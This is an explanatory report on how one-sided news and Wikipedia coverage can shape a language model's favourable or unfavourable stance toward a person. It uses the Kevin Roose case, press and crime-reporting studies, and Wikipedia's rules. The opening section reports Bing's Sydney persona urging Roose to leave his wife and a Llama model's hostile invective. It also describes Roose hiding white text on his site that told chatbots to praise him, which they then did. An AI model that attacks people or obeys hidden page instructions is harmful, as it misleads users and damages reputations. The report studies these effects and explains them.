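# How Skewed Source Coverage Shapes a Language Model's View of a Person

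## What it means for a model to take a view of a person

A large language model is a program that generates text after training on a very large collection of human writing. When someone asks a model about a named person, the answer often includes a judgement as well as facts. The model's evaluative stance towards that person is the favourable, neutral or unfavourable judgement that the text expresses or implies. The term describes only the text and leaves open whether a program can hold an opinion. The stance is based on what people have written about the person. For most people this is very little, and one newspaper or one determined critic may have produced nearly all of it. The stance might then follow that source's slant, meaning a consistent tilt for or against the person through the choice of facts, emphasis or words.

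Kevin Roose, for years a technology columnist at The New York Times, is a well-known case. On Valentine's Day 2023 he talked for two hours with Sydney, an alter ego of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, as he recalled in *What happened next when a chatbot told me to leave my wife*. Sydney's messages declared love for him and urged him to leave his wife. His front-page account set off a wave of press coverage. In *Shady Firms Say They're Already Manipulating Chatbots to Say Nice Things*, Harrison Dupré attributes chatbots' later tendency to portray him unfavourably to that coverage.

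Readers sent Roose screenshots of hostile answers for months, and he wrote about them in *How Do You Change a Chatbot's Mind?*, his New York Times column of 30 August 2024. In one case, a user asked a version of Llama 3, a Meta model with no connection to Bing, how it felt about Roose. The reply was several paragraphs of invective that ended "I hate Kevin Roose." The column also quotes a milder answer from Google's Gemini, that Roose's "focus on sensationalism can sometimes overshadow deeper analysis."

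Roose thought that other companies had scraped the Sydney stories from the web as training text, and that their models had come to link his name with the end of a chatbot. The web developer Baldur Bjarnason found this far too grand, and argued that a hostile answer shows only that the internet most often attaches hostile remarks to the name. The models certainly had human critics to echo, such as the sports and culture site Defector, which responded to one of Roose's columns on chatbots with a stream of insults. Both explanations trace the stance to text, but Roose's points to the Sydney stories and Bjarnason's to hostile remarks about Roose in general.

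Role-play is another possibility. *Sydney Telling Fables on AI and Humans* (Milička and Bednářová, 2026) points out that Sydney's messages, along with articles and posts about them, entered the training data of later models, which can now imitate the character. The researchers could elicit it with only the instruction "You are Sydney." The essay *What Is an 'AI Warning Shot'?* reports that the most striking Sydney-like samples came from a version of Llama 3.1 that Meta had not yet tuned into an assistant. A question about how a chatbot "feels" encourages the model to answer in character, and Sydney, a character with a grudge against Roose, was available to imitate. Such an outburst would reveal little about how the same model describes him in an ordinary biography.

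Roose then tried to repair his reputation. Experts advised him to get favourable information onto websites that AI systems often use as sources, and he added invisible white text to his own site asking models to portray him well. According to The Decoder's *New York Times writer exposes how AI models can be fooled*, chatbots were praising him within days. Training a new model takes far longer, so the new answers probably drew on pages that the chatbots had just fetched. One ChatGPT answer also repeated a deliberately absurd line from the hidden text, about a Nobel Peace Prize for building orphanages on the moon, but labelled it a joke. Roose's website now says that the attempt "worked, sort of", though he conceded that the improvement might be coincidence.

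The case suggests that published writing about a person can colour what unrelated models generate about that person, but it proves little else. It involves only one person, and nobody put the same questions to the same models about comparable columnists. Readers chose which screenshots to send. The Llama answer probably came from training and the later praise probably came from web search, so the "before" and "after" answers are not directly comparable. Roose is also exceptionally well known for a journalist. Much of the Sydney coverage drew on his own account of being unsettled by the chatbot. If the models had simply adopted the slant of whoever wrote most, their answers would probably have shown some sympathy for him.

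### How writing about a person reaches the answer

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of a model's training. Developers gather text, much of it from the web, and the model repeatedly predicts the next word or piece of a word. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the actual continuation a little more probable. This rewards likely text, whether or not it is fair. If complaints usually follow an official's name in the training text, the model becomes more likely to follow the name with a complaint. However, ten newspaper articles of 500 words each would make up only roughly one part in two billion of the about 15 trillion word pieces Meta used to train Llama 3.1.

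Post-training turns this text predictor into an assistant. Developers train it further on example conversations and on ratings of its answers, which shapes its tone, its caution and what it refuses to discuss. Mozilla's download page *Meta Llama 3.1 405B* offers the "base" model, meaning the model before post-training, and warns that it has not yet been tuned to follow instructions. Given a person's name, a base model may produce abuse where the tuned version writes a polite paragraph. The developer therefore partly determines the stance that a user sees.

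Parametric memory is whatever a model can recall from its trained weights without looking anything up. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, told The New York Times that text a model memorizes is "memorialized" there, but a model may retain nothing from a handful of articles. In retrieval, software fetches documents, usually through a web search, and gives them to the model as it answers. A chatbot with a search tool does not always use it, an issue Columbia Journalism Review examined in January 2026, and users often cannot tell whether a given sentence came from memory or retrieval.

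A model can also combine the two routes in one answer. In *When the Text Is Silent*, Wang and Song (2026) gave the names of 995 public figures to ordinary people in short invented texts, then asked three commercial models to label each person's occupation, age and country from the text alone. When a text stated facts that contradicted those of the famous namesake (a plumber in Winnipeg, for instance), no model answered from memory. When the text didn't give an occupation, GPT-5.6 Luna supplied the namesake's 17.0 percentage points more often than it did for invented control names. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash never did so. A famous name on a nearly empty job application also slightly raised Gemini's rating of the applicant's leadership, by 0.28 points on a ten-point scale. So a model may follow a fetched page on what it mentions and use memory to fill in some of what the page omits.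 Wang and Song tested only names that nearly every model recognises, and the pattern may not hold for a person about whom the weights contain very little.

Even with no trace of a person, a model has a prior, meaning the assumptions it makes from details such as a name or occupation before it has any specific information. Staufer and Morehouse (2026), in *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?*, audited eight models and built a tool that lets people inspect what a model links to their own name. In a follow-up, *Human-Centred LLM Privacy Audits* (2026), Staufer, Morehouse and colleagues found that GPT-4o could predict 11 of 50 features of everyday people with at least 60% accuracy. Some of these predictions may not require any memory of the individual, because a name alone hints at gender and native language. Correctly guessing a personal feature such as native language is also very different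 from judging someone's character. Still, the study provides evidence about ordinary people, which most research on this subject lacks.

A model's prior can also look like knowledge of a person. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna claimed to recognise 14 to 20% of Wang and Song's invented names as specific people. Some of those names may belong to real people, since the researchers screened out only those of notable people. Even so, a claim of recognition is weak evidence that a model has retained anything about an obscure person.

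### Error, selection and wording

Suppose Dora Pell is the water commissioner of a small town. She replaced the town's lead pipes, finishing eight months late and 4% under budget. A year later an auditor noticed that she had not filed two expense reports, and she filed them within a week.

One article reads, "Pell resigned after an audit showed that she had embezzled public money." Anyone with access to the town's records can show that this is false. If a model stated this as fact, it would be a hallucination, the usual term for a false or unsupported statement in a model's output.

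Another article reads: "Pell's pipe project finished eight months late. The following year an auditor found that she had failed to file two expense reports." Every word is true, but the article leaves out the saving and the prompt filing. A reader forms a poor opinion of her, and a fact-checker could not correct it by deleting sentences.

A third writer keeps all the facts: "Pell's pipe project finally limped home eight months late, though she scraped in under budget. Caught out by an auditor, she scrambled to produce two missing expense reports within a week." The tilt is in the verbs "limped", "scraped", "caught out" and "scrambled", and neutral ones would remove most of it.

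Media researchers make similar distinctions. *The Media Bias Taxonomy* (2023) separates linguistic bias, which works through word choice, from forms such as omission and informational bias, which work through content. *In Plain Sight* (Fan, White and colleagues, 2019) measured how common linguistic and informational bias are in American political news. Annotators read 300 articles on 100 events from Fox News, The New York Times and the Huffington Post, and marked the passages likely to sway a reader's feelings about a main figure. Of 1,727 such passages, 72.3% worked through information and 27.7% through wording, and 82% were unfavourable to their target. Nearly half of the informational passages were inside quotations.

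These labels are less reliable than the percentages make them look. Before discussion, two annotators' agreement on which passages to mark was only 0.34 for information and 0.14 for wording, on a scale where 1 is perfect. They decided whether a detail was slanted or merely relevant by checking whether another outlet had also included it. That works for national politicians, but if only one paper covers Dora Pell, there is no other article to compare. The selective portrait is therefore the hardest of the three to detect where coverage is thinnest.

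A portrait of a person can be unfavourable without being slanted. If Pell really had embezzled money, a fair account of her would be damning, and a model that reproduced it would be working correctly. So a hostile answer is not, by itself, evidence that the model's sources were slanted.

### Two measures of thin coverage

A sparsely covered person is someone about whom few documents exist, so that one author or outlet can supply most of them. Most people whose names appear in print are sparsely covered. The definition combines two quantities that can vary separately, the number of documents and the number of authors who wrote independently of one another. Four invented officials illustrate the difference, and for simplicity all the documents about them have the same length. The dominant source is whoever wrote the largest share of the text about a person, including copies.

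| Official | Documents | Independent authors | Documents from the largest source | Its share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coroner | 4 | 4 | 1 | 25% |
| Tax assessor | 4 | 1 | 4 | 100% |
| Harbour master | 40 | 2 | 38 | 95% |
| School inspector | 40 | 25 | 5 | 12.5% |

The harbour master is covered in 40 documents and the coroner in only four. But one reporter wrote either 38 of the 40 or a few that a chain of local websites reprinted, so that reporter's view will dominate what a model learns about the harbour master. The coroner's four documents have no dominant source. Sources also vary in how independent they are. Two reporters who rewrite the same press release are barely two sources, and many articles about Roose and Sydney go back to one conversation.

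The amount of coverage alone seems a poor guide to how a model treats even well-known people. *Same question, different history* (2026) found that models are more likely to credit a claimant when the question is in that claimant's national language. The length of the claimant's Wikipedia article in that language did not explain the advantage. Prominence and framing across the wider body of text might, but the data could not isolate them. In Wang and Song's experiment, the tendency to fill gaps from memory was much stronger for figures with sustained public attention (30.7 points) than for those with a single month's spike (7.3), while total page views made no statistically clear difference. Neither result concerns stance towards an obscure person, but both give a reason to record how coverage is distributed as well as how much there is.

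### The question

If the facts of a person's life stay the same, does the model's stance toward that person change with the slant of the dominant source, and does it change more when there is little coverage?

The facts to hold fixed are those about the person in the world. The facts on the page may differ, because leaving some out is one of the ways to slant an account. Imagine two archives about Dora Pell that are identical except that the dominant source is favourable in one and unfavourable in the other. Two otherwise identical models learn from them, or one model reads each in turn, and both archives meet the same question: "Who is Dora Pell?" Let S be the stance of the answer on a scale from −1 (wholly unfavourable) to +1 (wholly favourable), leaving aside for now how researchers score such a thing. The effect of slant is then

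D = S(favourable archive) − S(unfavourable archive).

If the answers score +0.3 and −0.4, D is 0.7. If both score −0.1, D is zero, and the mild disapproval must have another cause, perhaps the facts themselves or a prior about water commissioners.

The second half of the question is whether D grows as coverage thins. Volume and dominance, the two measures of sparsity, need separate tests. Cutting the archive from 40 documents to 4, while keeping the dominant source's share the same, shows the effect of volume. Keeping 40 documents and raising one author's share from 12.5% to 95% shows the effect of dominance. Comparing famous people with obscure ones can't separate the two effects, because it changes both volume and dominance, and usually the facts as well.

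When few documents cover a person, D could be large, because there is little to outweigh a slanted author. But a model may retain nothing from so few documents, in which case its answer from memory rests on the prior and D falls to zero. If so, slant would affect answers from memory most for people with moderate coverage, who have enough text for the model to retain but too few authors to balance a slanted one. Retrieval could still expose the most obscure people to slant, since a search for the tax assessor's name returns the same four articles by the same author and puts them in the model's context.

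## How news coverage of individuals becomes one-sided

News coverage of a person can become one-sided even when no reporter sets out to harm or flatter them. An editor decides that an event deserves a story, a reporter asks someone for an account of it, other outlets reprint the result, and somebody may or may not later find out how the matter ended. Each of these decisions can be reasonable and the archive can still hold only one side. Governments that control the press produce the same result on purpose. Prominent people get further stories, in which others can add to the account or dispute it, but people who get little coverage are often in the news for only one event.

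### Whose names appear, and for how long

Much of the evidence on this comes from Lydia, a program that scanned newspapers for people's names and counted the articles containing each one. *Only 15 Minutes* (van de Rijt, Shor and colleagues, 2013) used Lydia's records of about 2,200 English-language newspapers and magazines to measure how unequally the press distributes attention and how long that attention lasts.

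One study measured inequality in news coverage using every name in the available pages of The New York Times from five years between 1988 and 2008. In each year, about 60% of the coverage went to 1% of the names, and most names appeared only a handful of times. The distribution barely changed over the 20 years. It roughly follows a power law with an exponent of 1.1, so names with ten mentions are about 13 times as common as names with 100. The figures leave out everyone the newspaper never named.

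Attention also lasts longer at the top. Of the 2008 coverage that went to names with at least 100 mentions, 96% concerned people whose names had already been in the news three years earlier. An obscure name might appear in seven articles one year, five the next and none in the two years after that, while a well-known one might have 1,050, 1,250, 500 and 1,200. To compare such series, van de Rijt and colleagues calculated

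(variance − mean) / mean².

Subtracting the mean removes the variation that would occur if articles appeared at random around a steady rate. The score is 1.1 for the obscure series and 0.12 for the famous one.

So a thin record is usually a record of one period, and often of one event. If the event later turns out differently from how it first looked, reporters may have no regular stories about the person in which to mention the change. The counts are a limited guide to individuals, because Lydia could not separate people who shared a name, and a line in a list of race results counted as much as a full profile. The results did hold for the 71% of sampled names that probably belonged to no more than one person in the United States.

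Newspapers might mention women less than men simply because women and men hold unequal jobs, a possibility that Shor, van de Rijt and colleagues (2015) examined in *A Paper Ceiling*. Shor, van de Rijt and Fotouhi (2019) tested it more closely in *A Large-Scale Test of Gender Bias in the Media*, pairing each of 10,470 women from Wikipedia's occupational categories with a man of similar age in the same line of work. The median woman had 301 newspaper mentions a year and the median man had 385.

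Newspapers might mention men more often because readers are more interested in them. To test this, the researchers formed new pairs, matching people on their Wikipedia page views as well. The gap widened, to 300 mentions for the median woman and 826 for the median man, because women generally drew more page views than men in equivalent jobs. In one pair, the senators Susan Collins and Lindsey Graham had 9,204 and 9,313 page views a month, but an appendix by Shor and colleagues lists 107,616 newspaper mentions for Collins and 145,507 for Graham. In some groups, women had more mentions than men. Female judges had well over twice as many as the men matched with them, and female basketball players had more than four times as many.

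News coverage sends people to Wikipedia, so page views don't measure demand alone. Shor and colleagues argue that this makes their estimate conservative, since matching on views also removes part of the difference in coverage. A harder problem is that curiosity about someone's looks or marriage raises page views as much as interest in their work does, and an editor may have good reason not to cater to that curiosity. The gap between 385 and 301 is smaller, but easier to interpret as unequal treatment of people in similar positions.

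The difference is smaller still among politicians. Across 70 comparisons, most of them American or Canadian, women were on average 3.6 percentage points less visible than men, which is compatible with no difference. The gap reached 17 points in countries with proportional representation, all of them European. Only 18 of the 70 comparisons were adjusted for other differences between the politicians.

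None of these people are sparsely covered by this report's definition. Everyone in the 2019 sample had a Wikipedia page, and the typical person appeared in hundreds of articles a year. If the same preferences also affect people who get less coverage, they would help determine whether someone has four articles about them or forty, but the matched pairs cannot show that they do.

### The event behind the first story

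Officials and large companies routinely get into the news by holding press conferences, scheduling events to suit deadlines and sending out statements with quotable lines, as van de Rijt and colleagues describe in their review of earlier research. Reporters who regularly cover a subject such as city hall keep meeting the same people. Someone with no position or press office may have to do something disruptive to get a reporter's attention.

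The event that brings a little-known person into the news affects the slant of their record as well as its size. A company's new finance director may appear only in an announcement the company wrote, and a private citizen only in a report of an arrest. Both records are one-sided, the first favorable and the second unfavorable, and a reader would learn little about either person's character from them.

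The evidence is mixed on whether thin coverage is mostly hostile. Shor, van de Rijt and Kulkarni (2022), in *Women who break the glass ceiling get a “paper cut”*, scored the tone of coverage for nearly 14 million names in 1,323 American newspapers, including names that had appeared only once or twice. They used Lydia, a text-analysis system, to count positive adjectives, such as "successful", and negative ones, such as "ugly", in the same sentence as a name. Scores ranged from −1 for names that appeared only alongside negative adjectives to +1 for names that appeared only alongside positive ones.

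Among 42,862 people with Wikipedia pages, news coverage was more positive than negative for both women and men in every major field except crime. This is compatible with the mostly unfavourable slant that Fan, White and colleagues found, because they studied only political news, while Lydia scored adjectives in every section of the paper, including sport and entertainment. Negativity seems to depend heavily on the kind of event a story reports.

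The 2022 data also contain the best available comparison of tone at different levels of fame. Among people with one to ten mentions a year, women's coverage was 10 to 20% more positive than men's. This advantage shrank as mentions increased, and at around a million mentions men's coverage was more positive. Among people with Wikipedia pages, women's advantage fell by 0.03 on the scale for every tenfold rise in mentions. The decline remained after the researchers controlled for six broad fields of work, and they attribute it to harsher scrutiny of successful women. To check whether famous women had simply had worse things happen to them, the researchers scored the same people's encyclopedia biographies. Women's biographies were more positive than men's even among the most famous people.

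Another possible explanation for why obscure men score worse is that men are more often involved in crime, so more of them are in the news as suspects. The sample of 14 million can't rule this out because it has no information on occupation. The adjective count is also crude. It would count "A successful raid led to Pell's arrest" in Pell's favour, because "successful" and "Pell" share a sentence. Many such mistakes may cancel out over millions of names, but a single one can determine the score of somebody with two mentions.

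Newer work on politicians suggests that the relationship between gender and the tone of coverage varies. In *Beyond Neutrality*, Andrich (2025) tracked the tone of American political coverage through the 2010s using language-model classifiers, which account for context better than adjective counts do. The data covered 1,095 politicians and nearly 900,000 articles. Some women received more negative coverage than comparable men, but the pattern varied with party and the politician's existing visibility, according to TU Ilmenau's *New publication in the International Journal of Press/Politics* (2025). Earlier studies of politicians were split about evenly among finding more positive coverage of men, more positive coverage of women and no difference.

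A private person is most likely to acquire an unfavourable record through crime news, which is extremely selective. Dailey and Wenger (2016), in *Source Variety, Event Frequency, and Context in Newspaper Crime Reporting*, coded the local crime stories in six American dailies during March 2014. The papers served places with some of the highest and lowest crime rates for their size. The study's counts add up to 64 stories involving murder and 32 involving theft, in areas with about 46 murders and 5,060 thefts in an average month. One murder can generate several stories, so some murders may have received no coverage, but the papers almost certainly ignored nearly all thefts.

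A person accused of stealing will probably never be in the newspaper. The few who are, perhaps because the theft was odd or there was little other news that day, have a public record that thousands of others accused of the same thing lack. Race also affects who gets covered. Research has repeatedly found that American crime news overrepresents Black suspects and white victims relative to crime statistics. Comparing coverage with those statistics accounts for differences in arrest rates between groups, but it cannot show how a newspaper would have treated two particular people facing the same charge.

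### Whose account the story gives

Dailey and Wenger coded nearly 500 stories and found that 65% relied on a single source. Police officers were the most common source, making up 33% of the total. At the Courier-Post in Camden, New Jersey, 139 of 165 stories cited only one source, a law enforcement representative. The Detroit Free Press cited officers 48 times in the month studied and lawyers seven times, with judges and prosecutors counted separately.

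Coverage becomes one-sided mostly for practical reasons. Police can supply a name, a charge and a short narrative on the day of the arrest. The suspect may be in a cell, and lawyers often advise suspects not to talk. Eric Dick, an editor at The Indianapolis Star, told the researchers that information about crime was readily available but that the paper could not develop every story. The Courier-Post's crime stories averaged 192 words, which left little room for another version of events, and 23 of the 42 pictures printed with them were police mug shots.

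Every sentence in a story like this can be accurate, and if the story attributes the allegation to the police, it doesn't assert that the suspect is guilty. But the portrait is still selective because of the order in which people were available to talk. The sample of six papers over one month is small and old. It is more relevant to sparsely covered people than the studies of politicians and celebrities are, because local crime stories often concern people with no other public role.

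### How one report becomes many

News agencies sell stories to other outlets, which can print them unchanged. Newspapers with the same owner can share articles, and a website can rewrite a competitor's story in a few minutes. Gannett owned three of the six newspapers that Dailey and Wenger studied and had a minority share in a fourth. Dailey and Wenger did not trace copying between the newspapers, but the overlap in ownership shows why a list of different newspapers is weak evidence of independent reporting.

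An editor's decision to run a story also encourages others to run it. Van de Rijt and colleagues explain that sociologists include this among the ways attention leads to more attention. The first outlet has already judged the event newsworthy and done the reporting, so others can copy the story with little effort while it is fresh. Months later, a follow-up has to compete with that day's news, and an outlet that only copied the original may have no reporter following the case.

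Lydia's counts of fame do not separate copies from independent reports. To know whether a person has a dominant source, a researcher would have to compare the texts and trace each one to whoever first gathered the information.

### Accusation and outcome

Police often announce an arrest, but they gain little from publicising a dropped charge, which may be recorded only in a court file. Dailey and Wenger remark that newspapers commonly report an arrest and then ignore the later proceedings.

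Their own counts complicate the remark, because more than 30% of crime stories in five of the six papers dealt with the courts, which hardly suggests neglect. But the coverage was concentrated. At The Flint Journal, one murder trial accounted for eight of the 11 court stories. A newspaper can cover the courts heavily and still never report how most of its arrest stories ended. Dailey and Wenger coded one month of stories and did not follow suspects from arrest to verdict, so their figures can't show how often newspapers cover acquittals and dismissals.

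Edwin Marl, an invented school caretaker, has never been in the news. Police arrest him on suspicion of stealing from a charity fund, and a local reporter writes 200 words based on the police statement. Seven other outlets copy the article. Nine months later a jury acquits him, and the local paper's court correspondent, who attended the trial, writes a 50-word notice that no other outlet copies. The coverage now totals 1,600 words about his arrest and 50 about his acquittal.

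| What is counted | Arrest | Acquittal | Unfavourable share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 8 | 1 | 89% |
| Words | 1,600 | 50 | 97% |
| Independent accounts | 1 | 1 | 50% |

Eight of the nine documents about Marl trace back to the reporter who wrote the arrest story. Someone who traced the copies would find two accounts and give more weight to the later one, because a jury had heard the evidence, but counting pages would make the case against him look overwhelming. Even the notice of his acquittal has to mention the charge, so his name appears with theft in all nine documents.

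The example generalises easily. Suppose that n outlets report an arrest and that each also reports the acquittal with probability q. The expected numbers of documents are n and nq, so the unfavourable share is approximately

n / (n + nq) = 1 / (1 + q).

Copying an accusation widely does not raise the unfavourable share if the acquittal is copied just as widely, because the number of outlets cancels out. In Marl's case, one eighth of the outlets reported the verdict (q = 1/8), so the unfavourable share is 89%. If half had reported it, the share would be 67%, and if all had, it would still be 50%. The share would fall below half only if newspapers gave acquittals more coverage than arrests. The number of outlets can still matter, because a model is more likely to retain something about Marl from 80 documents than from eight.

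Corrections offer him little help. A newspaper corrects mistakes, and the arrest story contains none, because the police did arrest him. The editor could update the article with the verdict or remove it, but in many newsrooms somebody has to request this. Changing the original also leaves the seven copies as they were unless each outlet makes the same change. If the reporter had printed the wrong charge, a correction to the original wouldn't fix the copies either.

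Some publishers try to qualify an accusation when they first report it. Tusciaweb, a local news site in the Italian province of Viterbo, ends every article about an investigation, accusation or arrest with a reminder that the constitution presumes people innocent until a final conviction. VareseNews' *La buona prassi di Tusciaweb per la cronaca di giudiziaria* (2024) recommends the practice. The reminder requires no follow-up reporting and appears on the day most people read the story, but outlets that copy the article can easily omit it.

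Tusciaweb's reminder is no substitute for reporting the outcome, however. Suppose police arrest a second caretaker on the same charge and a jury convicts him. If eight outlets report each arrest and none reports either verdict, the coverage of the two men will be identical apart from their names, even if it includes the reminder in both cases. A reader or language model with only this coverage would have no basis for describing the innocent man more favourably than the guilty one.

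## How Wikipedia selects and describes people

A Wikipedia article can influence a language model far more than a news story of the same length. Developers choose how often to sample each source during pretraining, and many repeat Wikipedia because they consider its text unusually good. When OpenAI trained GPT-3 in 2020, it went through Wikipedia about 3.4 times but used only 44% of the filtered web crawl that supplied most of the text. A sentence in Wikipedia therefore came up nearly eight times as often as one in the crawl. *Is Wikipedia Politically Biased?* (Rozado, 2024) points out that Meta and Google have also described training models on Wikipedia. OpenAI kept GPT-4's training data secret, and Wikipedia's weight in most current commercial models is unknown.

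Volunteers write Wikipedia by summarising what others have published, so their articles can inherit the gaps and slant of the press. This can happen to someone with little press coverage only if they have an article.

### Rules for people with few sources

Under Wikipedia's notability guideline, as worded in 2024, a person normally qualifies for a separate article after receiving significant coverage in several reliable sources independent of them. Several publications by the same author or organisation usually count as one source. The stated reason is to avoid "representing only one author's point of view", which is the risk when one source dominates.

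Of the four invented officials in the first section, the tax assessor would fail this test because one author wrote all four of the assessor's documents. The harbour master's 40 documents would count as two sources at most. The coroner's four documents would count as four sources, so the coroner may have a better claim to an article than the harbour master if those documents go into enough detail. The school inspector would have the best claim.

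Wikipedia's neutrality policy, not the guideline, governs what an article contains once it exists. It requires editors to represent the significant published views in proportion to their prominence. If editors did accept an article on the harbour master, they would be summarising a record that one reporter dominates. They could follow the policy conscientiously and still reproduce that reporter's slant.

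Wikipedia's biographies of living persons policy sets stricter rules for every mention of a living person on any page. Editors must immediately remove contentious material that lacks a good source, whether favourable or unfavourable. They must seriously consider leaving out any accusation that someone who is not a public figure committed a crime, unless a court has convicted the person. They should also generally avoid writing a biography of a low-profile person whom reliable sources mention only in connection with one event, unless the event was significant and the person had a substantial, well-documented role in it.

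These rules would serve Edwin Marl, the acquitted caretaker, better than the newspapers did. He would have no biography, and an article about his school would probably not mention his arrest. But the policy also forbids editors to cite trial transcripts or other court records for claims about a living person. Suppose Marl were a famous headmaster and the national press had reported his arrest but not his acquittal. His biography could include the arrest, but an editor who found the verdict in a court file could not cite it. Editors may use a subject's own website within limits, so Marl could announce the verdict on his, but he would have to know to do so.

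Most sparsely covered people therefore have no Wikipedia article, and a model must learn about them from news stories and other websites. The extra weight in training goes to people who already have several sources. For people who only just qualify for an article, a short one based on three or four news stories may be the text about them that appears most often in the training data.

### Who has an article, and how editors describe them

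Bias can affect who has an article, what the article covers and how it is worded. Each must be measured separately, since an encyclopedia could leave out most female chemists and still describe the rest fairly. Researchers can check who has an article against a list of people compiled elsewhere, compare the content of articles about similar people, and count particular kinds of words to assess wording.

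Wagner, Graells-Garrido and colleagues (2016), in *Women Through the Glass Ceiling*, examined 893,380 biographies in the English Wikipedia, of which 15.5% were about women. A later count cited in *Survival of the Notable* (2024) put the share at 18.51%. Neither percentage shows how editors treat women, because historical sources also record far more men. In earlier work, Wagner's team found that men and women on three outside reference lists were equally likely to have Wikipedia articles, but the compilers of those lists may have demanded more of women. A study described in *Gender Gap Through Time and Space* (2015) found that Wikipedia's omissions were less gender-balanced than Encyclopaedia Britannica's, particularly among lesser-known people.

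If editors set a higher bar for women, the women who have articles should be better known on average than the men who do, and women should be scarcest among the least-known people with articles. To test this, Wagner and colleagues counted how many language editions of Wikipedia had an article about each person. Women made up 16.8% of the people born since 1900, but about 15.1% of those with an article in just one language. Across all periods, a woman's biography appeared in 13% more editions than a man's, after controls for profession and decade of birth.

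Both results are compatible with a higher bar, though the differences are small and editors may not be the cause. Obscure men might have more published sources than obscure women, which would fit the gap in newspaper mentions that Shor and colleagues found. Men might also be more likely to write articles about themselves.

The researchers analysed the content and wording of the opening sections of English biographies. Words about family, relationships and gender were more characteristic of women's biographies than of men's, but the difference was statistically clear only for people born before 1900. To study wording, they compared how often positive and negative words were adjectives, on the idea that adjectives generalise. "He is violent" describes a lasting trait, while "he hurt the victims" describes something he did. Positive words were almost 9% more likely to be adjectives in men's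 biographies than in women's, and negative words were 1.6% more likely to be adjectives in women's. The effect is very small and concerns how broadly editors phrase praise and blame, not how much of each they include.

### Comparing similar people

A simple comparison of men's and women's biographies is misleading because the men include many more athletes. Words like "league" and "season" are more common in the men's biographies because of what many of these men do for a living, but the comparison makes them look like a difference in how editors describe men. Field, Park and colleagues (2021) addressed this in *Controlled Analyses of Social Biases in Wikipedia Bios* by pairing each biography with one of a similar person.

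The researchers started with 444,045 English Wikipedia articles about living people, which editors had placed in categories such as "Pixar people" or "American short story writers". For each woman, an algorithm searched for the man whose categories overlapped most with hers. Rare shared categories counted for more than common ones, since two short story writers have more in common than two people in the category "Living people".

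An article with a long list of categories will overlap with almost anyone's. Dividing the overlap by the length of the list goes too far the other way and favours articles with hardly any categories. The researchers used a compromise, dividing by

0.7 × 9.3 + 0.3 × n,

where n is the number of categories in the candidate's article and 9.3 is the average number. The divisor is 8.0 for an article with five categories and 15.5 for one with 30, so the longer list incurs about twice the penalty rather than six times. They discarded any pair with fewer than two categories in common.

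After matching, the sports words dropped out of the terms most typical of men, leaving words such as "himself" and "wife". Matching also changed the results for race. The comparison group was Americans whose articles did not mark them as belonging to a racial minority. The researchers estimated that about 90% of this group was white. The table gives average article lengths in words.

| Group | Before matching | Comparison | After matching | Comparison |
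|---|---|---|---|---|
| African American | 902 | 711 | 943 | 959 |
| Asian American | 738 | 711 | 792 | 854 |
| Hispanic or Latino American | 973 | 711 | 1,017 | 1,027 |

When the researchers compared similar people, Asian Americans had shorter articles than their matches, and the other two groups showed no statistically clear difference in length. Before this matching, all three groups seemed to have longer articles than other Americans.

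Women's biographies were also shorter than those of matched men (669 words against 792) and had fewer edits (126 against 147). They appeared in fewer languages (5.4 against 6.1), the opposite of what Wagner and colleagues found. The results may differ because Field and colleagues matched people on much finer categories than profession, considered only living people and excluded stubs, the very short articles that editors have marked as unfinished. If a disproportionate number of stubs are about obscure men, leaving stubs out would raise the men's average. The higher bar for women is therefore a plausible but not established explanation of the earlier figures.

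Comparing articles across languages comes closer to holding the facts of a person's life constant. Field and colleagues found 912 African Americans who, like their matches, had articles in both English and Spanish. In Spanish, the African Americans' articles averaged 660 words and their matches' averaged 824. In English, the African Americans' articles were slightly longer, though the difference was not statistically significant. Each person's accomplishments are the same whatever the language of the article, so a lack of accomplishments cannot explain the shorter Spanish articles. Editors' interests or the sources available in Spanish might explain them.

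An article's length doesn't show its stance, since a short biography can be glowing. The researchers also compared what the articles covered. Sections on personal life took up 7.3% of the average article about a transgender woman, compared with 1.9% for matched men, often because they discussed her gender identity. This comparison used only 134 pairs. In a 200-word biography, a paragraph on personal life might leave little room for the person's work.

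### The tone of political names

Rozado measured something closer to evaluative stance in his report for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative American think tank. He collected 1,628 terms with political connotations, mostly the names of politicians, judges, journalists and organisations. For each, he took up to about 200 paragraphs from a 2022 copy of the English Wikipedia. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model, labelled how each paragraph treated the name as negative (−1), neutral (0) or positive (1), and Rozado averaged the labels. There were 175,205 labels, about 106 for each term, including labels for a few uncontroversial terms that he used to check the method.

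Rozado found that Wikipedia's text was, on average, more negative about right-of-centre figures than left-of-centre ones, a difference he calls mild to moderate. The pattern held for American presidents, members of Congress, governors, Supreme Court justices and journalists, and for Western prime ministers. He found no such pattern for British members of Parliament or American think tanks.

Nobody appears to have checked a sample of the labels by hand, an omission that Bayer (2024) criticised in a review for The Signpost, Wikipedia's community newspaper. GPT-3.5 labelled one paragraph negative even though it only reported, without taking a side, that a trade union had often clashed with fiscal conservatives, including the Yankee Institute, a Connecticut think tank. Mistakes of this kind would distort the comparison if they were more common for one party.

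A difference in tone may also have a cause outside Wikipedia. Rozado treats equal average sentiment as the neutral result, but Wikipedia's standard is fidelity to published sources. If one party's politicians had more scandals, or reliable newspapers criticised them more harshly, a faithful summary would be more negative about them. Bayer notes that people also disagree about which sources should count as reliable. Rozado answered a narrower objection, that conservatives might express more negative emotion themselves, by saying that he had asked the model to judge how the text treated the person, not what the person said. That is a reasonable answer, but differences in events or sources could still explain the difference in tone.

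The averages also hide wide variation. Among Western leaders, Tony Abbott had the most negative score and Scott Morrison was roughly tied for the most positive, though both were Australian prime ministers from the same centre-right party.

Rozado then looked for the same associations in an OpenAI embedding model, which represents words as lists of numbers so that words used in similar contexts are close together. He measured how close each political name was to favourable and unfavourable words, first in embeddings he had trained on Wikipedia alone and then in OpenAI's. The two sets of associations were mildly to moderately correlated. He considers Wikipedia's influence on the model the most likely explanation but concedes that something else may have influenced both. News coverage is an obvious candidate, because Wikipedia's editors cite it and models are trained on it directly.

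### Wikipedia and Grokipedia

In October 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia generated by its language model, Grok. Musk had accused Wikipedia of left-wing bias, and xAI presented Grokipedia as a more neutral alternative. Later models might train on its articles, which would make one company's model another source of information about everyone Grokipedia covers.

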